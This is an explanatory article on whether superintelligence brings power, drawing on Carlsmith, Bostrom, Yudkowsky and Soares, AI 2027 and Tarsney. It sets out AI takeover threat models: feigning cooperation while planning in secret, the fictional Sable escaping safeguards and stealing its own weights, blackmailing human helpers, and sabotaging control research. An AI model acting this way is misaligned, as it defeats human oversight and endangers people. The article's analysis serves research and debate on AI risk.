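# Does superintelligence imply power? The debate over intelligence, capability and the ability to act on the world

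## What intelligence, capability and power mean

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. Many writers on the dangers and promise of advanced AI assume that such a system would also be very powerful, able to seize control of governments if it wished, or to end most diseases within a few years. Others dispute that this power follows from intelligence. A brilliant person without money, staff or legal standing may achieve very little, and people of ordinary intellect have ruled empires. Yet humans dominate every other species on Earth, and most explanations of this start with the human mind.

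There are three views in this debate. The superintelligence view is that cognitive ability far above the human level would bring decisive power, whatever position the system started from. The normal technology view is that the effects of AI depend on how people and institutions use it, as they did with electricity and the internet. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The social-power view, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel defends in *The mistake of conflating intelligence* (2026), is that power comes mainly from authority, trust and the cooperation of many people. People who hold these views disagree about facts and also use the same words for different things.

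### Two senses of intelligence

In one common sense, intelligence is cognitive ability: skill at reasoning, learning, predicting and planning, regardless of what its owner is in a position to do. Carlsmith (2021) uses the word this way in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith uses "more intelligent than humans" to mean better at things like planning, learning, communicating and remembering, and a footnote excludes broader notions such as "achieving objectives". A system may be far ahead of people in one of these skills and behind in another. Carlsmith thinks comparison is still possible, since a mansion can be a better house than a shack even though houses differ in many respects. Narayanan and Kapoor are more sceptical, and deny that anyone can place different species on a single scale of intelligence.

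In the other sense, intelligence is success at reaching goals. The best-known version comes from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they reviewed psychologists' definitions and found that most describe an individual dealing successfully with surroundings it does not fully know. They condensed these into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They also discuss a statement by 52 experts that describes intelligence as a general mental capability for reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning from experience. Legg and Hutter reply that intelligence in their sense is the effect of such capacities, whatever those capacities are. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) compares their definition with one of several alternatives, by the AI researcher Pei Wang, who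 stresses the capacity to adapt with too little knowledge and too few resources.

Legg and Hutter went on to turn their sentence into a number. They picture an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, the agent answers with an action, and the exchange continues. In one of their examples the environment tosses two coins each round, the agent guesses how many heads will come up, and a correct guess earns a dollar. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one. An agent that keeps count will notice if the coins are biased and change its guess. The universal intelligence of an agent is then

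$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

where the symbols have these meanings:

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward. The goal is part of the environment, because the environment hands out the reward.
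- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment. It halves with every extra bit, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million.
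- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the result, the agent's weighted performance over all the environments in $E$.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer built for chess, scores very low on this measure, because chess is one complex environment with a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing in the rest. A crude program that records which actions have brought rewards, and mostly repeats them, scores higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible environment and always picks the action with the highest expected reward, has the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI, and nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly, because $K$ is not computable. The weights rest on Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this basis for the weights but endorses the link between intelligence and performance in decisions.

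Because $\Upsilon$ averages over environments, a high score doesn't guarantee success in any particular one. Legg and Hutter mention an environment in which the reward is the same whatever the agent does, so the most intelligent agent does no better than one that acts at random. They also give credit for good choices rather than good results. In another of their examples, a man points to twenty $10 notes in turn and hands over each one if the player answers "yes". The player doesn't know that answering "yes" to the thirteenth note means being shot. "Yes" is still the intelligent answer, and a less intelligent player who answers "no" survives by luck.

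### The dilemma in the definitions

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) adopts a definition of power from philosophy, the ability to achieve a range of goals. Legg and Hutter define intelligence in nearly the same way. If both definitions stand, a superintelligence is powerful almost by definition, and there is little left to debate. However, the word "intelligent" then applies to people in odd ways. Patel points out that Stalin would count as the most intelligent person who ever lived. The definitions also make forecasting harder. A machine that could prove theorems beyond every living mathematician would not count as superintelligent for that reason alone, and observers would have to see what it could bring about in the world before they could apply the word.

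If intelligence means cognitive ability, this problem doesn't arise, but the link to power becomes an empirical claim that needs evidence. Test results in mathematics or programming are evidence of cognitive ability. Concluding that a system could control companies or armies takes a further step. That step is easy to miss when an argument changes the meaning of "intelligence" partway through. Such an argument starts from tests showing that AI systems are getting more intelligent and concludes that a sufficiently intelligent system achieves its goals, which is true only if intelligence already means the ability to achieve goals.

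The mathematical definitions separate power from intelligence more clearly than the two sentences do. To measure power, Turner and colleagues start from a position, $s$, and a large collection of possible goals. For each goal, they calculate the reward that the best possible policy would collect from that position, and then they average over the goals. They also adjust this average to better capture control over the future. Their measure compares positions while assuming perfect skill, whereas Legg and Hutter measure intelligence by holding the agent fixed and varying the environment. In a card game, power would correspond to the quality of the hand and intelligence to the skill of the player. What anyone achieves depends on both, and much of the dispute about superintelligence is over how far greater skill can make up for a worse position.

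### Capability

Capability, which lies between cognitive ability and power, is what a system can do on specified tasks when it has the chance. Benchmarks measure capability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes it from agency, which concerns how a deployed system selects and carries out actions in pursuit of a task. The same model can answer single questions for one customer and run a continuing process of planning, action and feedback for another, with the same capability but very different effects. A system's effects also depend on its reach. A system of modest capability may have large consequences because millions of people use it or because it sits at a critical point in some operation.

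The tasks used to define capability can partly settle in advance whether it implies power. Carlsmith defines "advanced capability" as outperforming the best humans at tasks that, when performed at an advanced level, grant significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion and business, military and political strategy. A system that meets this condition has a route to power by definition, but it is still an open question whether the listed tasks grant power to whoever performs them best. A strategist may write the better plan and still need a general to adopt it. Similarly, if the "virtually all cognitive domains" in the definition of superintelligence include persuasion and political judgement, then a superintelligence can by definition do some of the things that power consists of. Much less follows about its power if they include only science, mathematics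 and engineering.

### Power

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that writers on the dangers of AI seldom explain at length what they mean by power. The definitions they do give overlap but differ. Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines it as the ability to influence outcomes in the world, or more exactly their probabilities. Carlsmith counts as power anything that helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives, such as money or control over widely useful technologies like computing and energy generation.

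By Carlsmith's definition, cognitive ability is already a kind of power, because it too helps almost any agent with almost any objective. Tarsney likewise lists cognitive enhancement, along with resources and information, among the ways to gain power. The question about superintelligence then becomes whether an agent with great cognitive ability and little else can use it to gain money, equipment and control over people, and how much of these a given level of ability would yield.

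Political philosophers have long distinguished power over people from power to do things. Power over someone is the ability to get that person to do what they would not otherwise do. Power to do things is the capacity to take a broad range of actions. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, but with the players' consent and for their good. The coach has power over the players but does not disempower them. Bales calls illegitimate power over others domination, and domination always comes at somebody's expense. Gaining power to do things need not, since a researcher who finds a cure for cancer gains wealth and freedom of action, and the patients gain freedom of action too.

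Bales uses the distinction to criticize a quick argument that AI will disempower humans. The argument is that AI systems will seek power because it is useful for most goals, and that people will therefore lose power because one party's gain is another's loss. But the power useful for most goals is power to do things, and one party's gain is another's loss only when the power is domination. Other arguments may still show that people would lose power. An AI system might take resources that people need, or find that controlling people is the easiest way to get work done or to stop them from switching it off. These possibilities depend on circumstances, and each needs its own support. The distinction also matters for evidence, because designing a working vaccine shows that an AI has some power to do things, but not that it can make a health ministry approve the vaccine.

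### Affordances

An agent's affordances are the actions open to it, such as running code, spending money, sending messages and giving orders that others will follow. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for the extent of an AI's possible actions, and hence its capacity to create the outcomes it desires. The paper gives the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but paralysed. Such a person may be very intelligent, but has no affordances and so cannot act on the world.

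The example refutes little beyond the idea that intelligence produces power even without any means of acting, because having no means at all is a special case. Real patients can often still blink or move their eyes, and they can do a good deal by communicating with an attentive listener. Bengio and colleagues similarly point out that an AI in a sandbox, a computer environment sealed off from the outside, can still affect its human operators through what it writes to them. Internet access greatly widens its affordances. Bengio and colleagues warn against treating being limited to the internet as a severe restriction, since human hackers have done a lot of damage from a keyboard and the leader of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely. Robots would widen an AI's affordances further. Almost every system anyone would bother to build lies between the paralysed patient and the remote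 executive, and most of the disagreement is about systems in that range.

### Four claims that people run together

"Intelligence brings power" can mean at least four things:

- Intelligence is power. This is a claim about meaning, true if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals and false if it is cognitive ability.
- Intelligence and power are correlated: those who have more of the one tend to have more of the other.
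- More intelligence causes more power: raise an agent's cognitive ability, leave everything else alone, and its power goes up.
- Enough intelligence suffices for any amount of power, wherever the agent starts.

A correlation can hold without causation. Rich families may give their children both a better education and better connections, and the children's later power may come from the connections. The causal claim can also be true while the claim of sufficiency is false. Let $P$ be an agent's power, $c$ its cognitive ability and $a$ its affordances at the start. If $P = a \times c$, more cognitive ability always helps, and with enough of it the agent can reach any level of power, unless $a$ is zero, as it is for the paralysed patient. If $P = a \times c/(1+c)$, more cognitive ability still always helps, but power can never exceed $a$. Raising $c$ from 1 to 9 takes the agent from half of that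 ceiling to nine-tenths of it, and any further increase can add at most the remaining tenth.

These are toy formulas, and nobody has measured the real curve. Economists would call its slope the returns to intelligence, meaning how much more an agent can achieve with each gain in cognitive ability if other things stay fixed. In practice they don't, because an agent can use its existing affordances to acquire more of them. That possibility is a large part of the case for the superintelligence view. Even if sufficiency holds in principle, it may take more cognitive ability than any real system will have.

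People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another. The usual example is human dominance over other animals, which is consistent with a correlation between intelligence and power across species and suggests a causal link. Carlsmith, who takes the danger from AI seriously, warns against relying on this example too heavily. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. Carlsmith also notes that the most powerful human actors have been groups equipped with technology, such as countries and corporations, so a claim that is true of a species may not be true of one member. Carlsmith does not regard this point as a refutation, because AI systems could also form groups and build technology.

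### Being able to gain power and wanting to

Much of the literature on AI and power concerns motive. Its central idea, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same things, because those things are useful for nearly any goal. Power is a leading candidate. Thorstad objects that an agent need not pursue something just because it is useful. Money would help him with many goals, but that doesn't mean he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

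Tarsney formalizes the separation between what an agent can do and what it wants. He represents the agent's situation as a decision tree, a branching diagram with points where the agent chooses, points where chance determines what happens, and final outcomes at the tips. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at every choice point. Combined with the chances in the tree, it produces a lottery, meaning a probability for each outcome. The set of all lotteries the agent could obtain with its available strategies represents what it can do. A separate utility function represents what it wants by assigning a value to each outcome.

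Tarsney defines a more powerful position as one that offers a larger set of lotteries, and he considers four meanings of "larger". For each, he asks what a random agent would do, meaning one that maximises its expected utility and whose utility function is drawn at random, with no bias towards any outcome.

| Definition | Position A gives more power than position B when | A random agent with a choice between A and B |
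|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and others besides | is more likely to choose A, but not certain to |
| Interiority | all of B's lotteries lie strictly inside A's set, so that A adds something in every direction | chooses A with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | inclusion holds after the outcomes in B swap labels | is at least as likely to choose A as B |
| Permuted interiority | interiority holds after the outcomes in B swap labels | is more likely to choose A, but not certain to |

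An all-purpose resource such as money comes close to interiority because it improves the agent's chances whatever its goal. The permuted versions reflect the idea that power should not depend on which outcomes the agent can reach. For example, a student who can enter any of three branches of medicine is no freer than one who can enter any of three branches of law.

Many positions cannot be ranked by how much power they give. In a case adapted from Tarsney, there are four possible outcomes. Position A lets an agent rule out one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Position B lets the agent raise the chance of one outcome to one half, leaving each of the others with a chance of one sixth. An agent that finds three outcomes excellent and one terrible will prefer A, while an agent that finds one excellent and three terrible will prefer B. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of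 positions can avoid this difficulty without further knowledge of what agents want. So if an AI system and a government can each do things that the other cannot, there may be no answer to whether the AI system has more power.

Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1, clearly ranks highest, because no agent that maximises expected utility would prefer any other position to it. It need not involve conflict. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers, but who are so deferential that they would accept any other suggestion. Each of them has absolute power over the toppings. When people want different things and will not give way, one person has the power to get an outcome only if the others cannot prevent it.

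The agents in these trees always find their best strategy, so cognitive ability enters the model mainly through its effect on information. An agent that learns something without giving anything up, or that gets better at drawing conclusions from what it has already observed, can still do whatever it could have done before by ignoring the new knowledge. Its set of lotteries may therefore grow but cannot shrink. Tarsney uses this to explain why agents would seek information, but it also supports a weak version of the claim that more intelligence causes more power. The gain could be any size, including zero.

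The results about random agents don't establish what real AI systems will want, because developers do not draw goals at random. Tarsney allows that training may produce systems with no inclination to seek power. Carlsmith's argument for existential risk accordingly has one premise that some AI systems will seek power in harmful ways and another that this will go as far as disempowering humanity. Thorstad's objection is about whether AI systems will seek power, not what a superintelligence could do if it tried. The second question would matter even if no AI system ever wanted power for itself, because the people who gave it orders might.

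## The view that superintelligence would bring decisive power

Supporters of the superintelligence view believe that a system far more intelligent than people could overcome all human opposition if it tried. Their arguments differ in detail but share a structure. The philosophers Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, call this structure the Ur-argument for existential risk from AI. It has six premises:

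1. Intelligence: people can build AI systems that are smarter than humans and have goals.
2. Capability: such systems would be extremely effective at pursuing their goals.
3. Power-seeking: natural pressures would push them to pursue power at humanity's expense, unless safeguards or well-chosen goals prevented it.
4. Non-alignment: by default, those safeguards and goals will be missing.
5. Incentive: people will want to build such systems despite the risks.
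6. Superiority: once the systems exist, people will find it extraordinarily difficult to stop them from gaining power and doing harm.

The conclusion is an existential catastrophe, in which human flourishing is at best much reduced.

The argument moves from "smarter" to "more powerful" in premise 2. If "smarter" refers to cognitive ability, this premise is an empirical claim. If it means better at achieving goals, the premise is true by definition, but premise 1 becomes harder to establish, because showing that machines can reason well would not be enough. Premise 6 adds a comparison with the system's opponents. A system could be very good at achieving its goals and still lose to eight billion people with armies, police forces and AI systems of their own.

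Levinstein and Rushing mostly examine premise 3, but they also show how much further argument is needed to get from premise 2 to premise 6. They distinguish goal robust power, which is being well placed to reach a goal whatever happens, from resource control power, which is control over resources that matter to humanity. A traveller with money for a taxi has more goal robust power than one without, because the bus may break down. The president of the United States has resource control power, including power to direct other people. Effective planners can be expected to want goal robust power. Whether they also want resource control power depends on their goals and on what Levinstein and Rushing call their non-cognitive endowment. An AI that started with internet access but no body or funds might find it simpler to trade with people than to overpower them. It might choose takeover if it saw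 people as a threat to its survival, or needed large amounts of a material that they need too. Levinstein and Rushing estimate a 25% chance that an advanced system would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

### Bostrom's superpowers and Carlsmith's condition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave premise 2 its best-known defence. Bostrom (2016), in *Superintelligence*, a book first published in 2014, starts from the human brain, which has some capabilities that other brains lack and to which the species owes its dominant position. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and Bostrom argues that the fate of humans would likewise depend on a machine superintelligence. He then asks which abilities would matter most to an AI that wanted to take control of the world. The researcher Katja Grace lists his six "cognitive superpowers" in *Superintelligence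 8* (2014), a guide to the chapter:

| Superpower | What the AI could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | making itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | escaping human control, winning support and getting people to act |
| Hacking | stealing computer hardware, money and infrastructure |
| Technology research | creating military force, surveillance and space transport |
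| Economic productivity | earning money to spend on the takeover |

An AI need not start with all six superpowers. One that was very good at AI research could use that skill to give itself social skills. But Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. An AI with the strategizing superpower could therefore outplan every government, company and army together, including those with AI advisers. A system with several such abilities would be powerful almost by definition, so the dispute shifts to whether one system could get that far ahead while everyone else was improving too.

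Bostrom calls a big enough lead a "decisive strategic advantage". Morey, in notes on Bostrom's book, defines this as superiority so great that rivals cannot effectively contest power. Its holder could form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. In Bostrom's scenario, researchers first build a "seed" AI that helps to improve itself. The AI then comes to do most of the work of improving itself and acquires whatever superpowers it lacks. Next it makes a long-term plan in secret while pretending to cooperate. Finally it acts openly, perhaps starting by killing people to remove opposition.

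*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the book's logic done at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, lists "Superpower" as a separate premise from those about what the AI would want. This premise states that the superintelligence has the "cognitive and physical means" to control any resources on Earth. The physical means matter because the book's six superpowers are all cognitive, and something has to convert them into machines, buildings and people's obedience.

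Another of Bostrom's ideas is in tension with the emphasis on intelligence. He asks what abilities a "wise singleton" would need to take over much of the accessible universe. A singleton has no opponents and no internal conflict, and a wise one is also patient and careful about existential risks. He thinks the threshold is low and that human intelligence is already above it. If he is right, humanity lacks the unity and patience for that project, and more cognitive ability may or may not supply them.

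Carlsmith's condition of "advanced capability" is much easier to meet than Bostrom's, because a system has to outperform only the best humans at tasks that grant power, not civilization as a whole. He also requires that the systems make and carry out plans using a model of the world, and that this model represent reasonably well what they would gain by having power over people. In his argument, harmful power-seeking by many deployed systems can add up to the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone, even if no single system wins. A system could meet Carlsmith's conditions and still be only one of many clever strategists, so whether disempowerment follows depends on how many such systems there are, how fast they work and how badly people respond.

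### Yudkowsky and Soares

The most confident statement of the view comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the problem for two decades. According to the publisher's description of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a superintelligence "would crush us" in a conflict with humanity. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the book's online supplement, divides intelligence into predicting what will happen and steering events towards a chosen outcome. Steering is close to the ability to achieve goals, so intelligence defined this way is already close to power.

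Much of their case concerns the advantages of computers over brains. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) notes that transistors can switch states at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. Engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times as much computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the size of human brains. MIRI also points to AlphaGo Zero, a program that in three days went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to far surpassing every human player. This is good evidence that human ability is not a natural upper limit, but weaker evidence about politics or engineering, because a computer can practice Go by playing millions of games against itself under exactly the same rules as a real match.

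Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know how a superintelligence would win. They compare it to Stockfish, a chess program that would predictably beat a human champion even though nobody can predict its moves. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus's (2025) review of their book, quotes another comparison, in which humanity would resemble a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army.

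These analogies support the idea that one can predict an outcome without predicting how it will come about. In them, however, the stronger side also starts with the means to win. Stockfish has the same pieces as its opponent, and it could not give checkmate with a lone king however well it played. The modern army already has modern weapons. A newly trained AI would have no comparable resources unless its developers or users had already given it wide access to the world, so Yudkowsky and Soares need to explain how it would get them.

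They also argue that superintelligence may not be necessary. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) reports their view that an AI comparable to a "moderately genius human" would outcompete humanity, partly because it could copy itself almost at once, while people need about 20 years to raise an adult. On their account, the copies could also think faster, work around the clock and share a goal. Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, defends a similar claim in *AI could defeat all of us combined*. He imagines a rapidly growing population of highly skilled humans, about as large as the world's population, living on another planet and trying to bring down our civilization using only the internet. Most people would consider that a serious threat, and Karnofsky thinks they should worry about a large population of AIs for the same reason. This version of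 the argument relies less on brilliance than on numbers and coordination, which people who hold the social-power view consider the main sources of power.

### From words and code to physical means

Accounts of how an AI could go from running on a computer to controlling the physical world have much in common. The AI starts with only words and code, earns or steals money, gets people to help it, develops new technology and ends up with machines that it controls directly. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this sequence with a story about a fictional AI named Sable.

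Sable first has to escape supervision. It gets around its safeguards, steals a copy of its own weights (the numbers that determine an AI model's behaviour) and runs the copy where nobody is watching. This works only if the developer's security is poor and its staff miss or ignore the signs. Kraus observes that each obstacle in the story also gives defenders an opportunity. Companies could protect the weights better, take warning signs seriously, and have cheap AI models read all of a more capable model's output. He also finds the society in the story implausibly passive. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, yet its makers do no real safety testing and no meaningful regulation exists.

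The next step is getting money. AI Frontiers cites the book's example of @Truth_Terminal, a language model with an account on the social network X. It asked for funds to rent a server and came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency from its audience's donations. The case suggests that strangers will send money to an AI that asks for it, but the model was far from superhuman, so it shows little about how much more a superhuman system would collect. In the discussion below Grace's guide, one participant feared an AI trader that acquired a large share of the world's wealth. Another replied that the world would close its stock markets, or make buyers sign on paper in person, before it tolerated such dominance. Money gives power only while other people accept it and enforce ownership of what it buys, so a rich AI would still depend on banks, courts and trading partners, or on hiding its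 ownership.

The system could use money to pay people to act for it, and stolen secrets to blackmail them. Neither requires extraordinary powers of persuasion, since employers get people to do things every day by paying them. But helpers can refuse, talk to the police or keep the money, and secrecy is harder to maintain as their number grows. Recruiting helpers would be much easier if the AI could persuade people far better than any human can, which is a separate empirical question. It would also be easier if people didn't realise they were working for an AI, or didn't mind.

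Technology would come next, on the assumption that thinking can replace much of the slow work of experiment. By Kraus's summary, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence working in biochemistry to run advanced simulations, extract all the information in existing observations, design with wide safety margins to allow for remaining uncertainty, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that these techniques could bring very large gains in speed, but he doubts that they would make it easy to invent the microscopic self-replicating factories in Sable's story, especially for a system only moderately above the human level. How far thought can replace trial and error also depends on limits in physics and computation.

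The last step is physical production. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, has described a way to achieve it without exotic inventions. As Rodriguez summarizes an interview with him, governments or companies would convert car factories to make robots, much as countries at war have converted civilian factories to make weapons. Superintelligences in a data centre would control the robots' movements. In the meantime, the superintelligences could coach unskilled human workers through construction tasks by phone. Kokotajlo expects people to want this because whoever first builds a robot economy will gain enormous economic and military advantages. His account therefore depends on competition leading people to voluntarily give superintelligences the physical means to act.

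An AI that won control would still need electricity, spare parts and new chips. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, describes the point at which it could manage without people. She calls AI systems self-sufficient if they and the factories, mines, chip plants and robots connected to them could keep growing with no human labour, mental or physical. Such systems could maintain and repair themselves even if a plague killed everyone. Before AI systems are self-sufficient, an AI that destroyed humanity would also destroy its own supply chain, so it would have a reason to wait or cooperate.

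If an AI's route to decisive power has five steps, each with an 80% chance of success, it succeeds only about a third of the time. Supporters of this view would object that the AI could try several routes at once and change its plan when one failed. Skeptics would answer that a failed attempt alerts the defenders. The case for decisive power is strongest if the AI can prepare without revealing itself, or if people speed up the process because they profit from it.

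### Recursive self-improvement in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a story with forecasts attached, in 2025. Events in it move quickly because of recursive self-improvement, in which better AI speeds up the work that produces still better AI. Eli Lifland, a co-author, describes the sequence in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview on the podcast AXRP. By early 2026 in the scenario, AI makes progress in AI software 1.5 times as fast as it would be with humans alone. In 2027 AI takes over all the programming in AI research, and later the rest of the research. The leading company has a superintelligence about a year after programming is automated.

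Whether AI research speeds up or slows down as the AI improves depends on how steeply returns diminish. Suppose that each time an AI's research ability doubles, it does research twice as fast, but that each doubling requires $d$ times as much research as the one before. Each doubling then takes $d/2$ times as long as the last. If $d = 1.5$ and the first doubling takes four months, the next two take 3 and 2.25 months, and even an endless series would be over within 16 months. If $d = 3$, the doublings take 4, 6, 9 and 13.5 months, so progress slows down even though the AI keeps getting better. Real doublings would stop somewhere, and they would depend on chips and experiments too. Lifland acknowledges diminishing returns and much uncertainty about the feedback loop. He thinks the authors' estimates make a very fast takeoff quite plausible, but he does not think they prove it.

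Self-improvement matters to the superintelligence view partly because it could turn a small lead into a large one. In *AI 2027*, China steals the leading American company's model and stays only a few months behind, but AI systems are improving so quickly that a few months can mean a big difference in ability. Speed also gives governments less time to notice a danger and agree on what to do. In the scenario, signs appear that the AI is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control, and a committee of officials and company leaders must decide whether to slow down with China close behind.

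Self-improvement alone does not show that more cognitive ability would bring more power. If power levels off as cognitive ability rises, an AI that improves itself a thousandfold may gain only a little influence. The scenario *AI 2027* describes other ways an AI could gain power. In the ending where the race continues, companies and governments deploy the AI everywhere because it is so capable, and perhaps also because it is somewhat persuasive. In 2028, robots build more robots in an "industrial explosion". By 2030 people may still formally approve decisions, but the AI is in control, because any country that didn't put its AI in charge would lose to one that did. The AI then kills almost everyone. In the other ending, the leading company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer method, its AI turns out to share human goals, and much of the rest happens the same way. In both endings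 people hand the AI much of its power, a process that the physicist Anthony Aguirre describes as AI absorbing power.

Lifland says the story follows what he and his co-authors thought most likely on the main points, with added details that are individually improbable. His own median date for broadly superhuman AI was around 2031 after he worked on the first forecast. The team also tried to write a good ending that would still work if the control problem took longer than a few months to solve, but could not find one that seemed realistic.

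### The argument from species

All these accounts rely on the example of human dominance over other animals. The simplest version of the argument is that humans control the future of chimpanzees because humans are smarter, so a machine smarter than humans by a similar margin would control the future of humans. One measure of this dominance is population growth. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, puts the human population at perhaps a few hundred thousand 70,000 years ago and more than eight billion now, an expansion unmatched by any other large-bodied organism.

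David Chapman, in *Better without AI*, objects that the timing is wrong. He argues that for hundreds of thousands of years humans had the brains but were no more powerful than chimpanzees. Technologies that greatly increased human power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution and not because people became innately more intelligent. He says the same of the industrial revolution. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, also notes that the great leap in human power did not come shortly after the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated. If power rose enormously while brains stayed about the same, something other than individual cognitive ability explains the rise.

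Chapman's claim about early humans is too strong. A participant in the discussion of Grace's guide noted that Stone Age humans spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did, and another agreed that stone tools, clothing and fire were enough for them to settle in new climates. But most of the objection still holds. A hunter-gatherer of 20,000 years ago had far less power over nature than a modern engineer has, and differences in brains don't explain the gap.

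The usual reply is that intelligence made culture possible. Chimpanzees have had just as long to accumulate science and have not done so. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich's "cultural brain hypothesis" gives this reply some support but changes its meaning, because it holds that brains and culture developed together. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) explains that individuals who were better at acquiring and passing on culture had more success, and that humans evolved a long childhood in which the brain stays plastic and can absorb large amounts of inherited knowledge. Henrich also argues that larger and better connected populations accumulate know-how faster, and cites studies of traditional tools in Polynesia and Oceania that compare islands of different sizes. The islanders all had human brains, so a difference in technology that follows population is evidence that population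 size and contact matter in their own right.

It is therefore unclear which human ability an AI would need more of. A commenter on Grace's guide asks why general intelligence should be the key, when the history of culture points at least as directly to storing, retrieving and communicating information. AI systems may be very good at those things, because they learn from trillions of words that people have written, and one copy can pass on what it has learned without the years of schooling that people need. Chapman's objection therefore shows that the human species is better compared with a large population of AIs sharing knowledge than with a single mind that scores higher on some scale of intelligence. It doesn't show that AI would be weak. It also leaves open how much human know-how came from trying things out in the world, which copies in a data centre can't do by thinking.

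Another weakness is that the argument generalizes from one case, human dominance over other animals. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* argues that if smarter animals dominate less smart ones, the rule should hold for other pairs of species too, but it finds one great divide between humans and the rest instead of a steady relationship. The computer scientist Ernest Davis made a related criticism of Bostrom, quoted in Grace's guide, that the much larger growth in brains before humans appeared brought no comparable gain in power. Davis asks why a superintelligence should relate to a human as a human does to a mouse, and not as an elephant does to a mouse. An elephant has a much larger brain than a mouse but does not rule mice. On this evidence, power may jump when a species crosses some threshold, such as cumulative culture, and change little on either side of it. It is unknown whether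 another threshold lies above the human level, and one case is not enough to settle the question.

Vinding adds that humans can understand more about a superior opponent than chimpanzees can. Chimpanzees grasp almost nothing of human politics or science, whereas humans can use physics, game theory and evolutionary theory to describe some of the limits and pressures that any future intelligence would face. This makes humans less helpless than the analogy implies, but understanding is a limited defence, since chess masters fully understand the rules that bind Stockfish and still lose to it.

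Klotz's own objection is about how long species survive. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, without anything like general intelligence. But a species can last a long time without being able to do much. Klotz accepts that general intelligence gives humans extraordinary power to achieve other ends, and mentions a finding that birds with relatively larger brains have lower death rates in the wild. His examples cast doubt on whether intelligence is good for a species in the long run, but they leave the link between intelligence and power largely intact.

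### The argument from conquest

Cases in which one group of humans conquered another avoid the problem of comparing species. In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Kokotajlo used three of them to argue against the idea that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, over 200,000 of them in its capital, Tenochtitlán. Cortés took the emperor hostage in his own palace, defeated a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him, fled the capital with heavy losses and returned in 1521 to conquer it. Francisco Pizarro entered the still larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, seized its emperor at a meeting and ruled through him and later through puppet emperors, though complete Spanish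 control took decades. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513, even though some of his enemies had more cannons and gunpowder.

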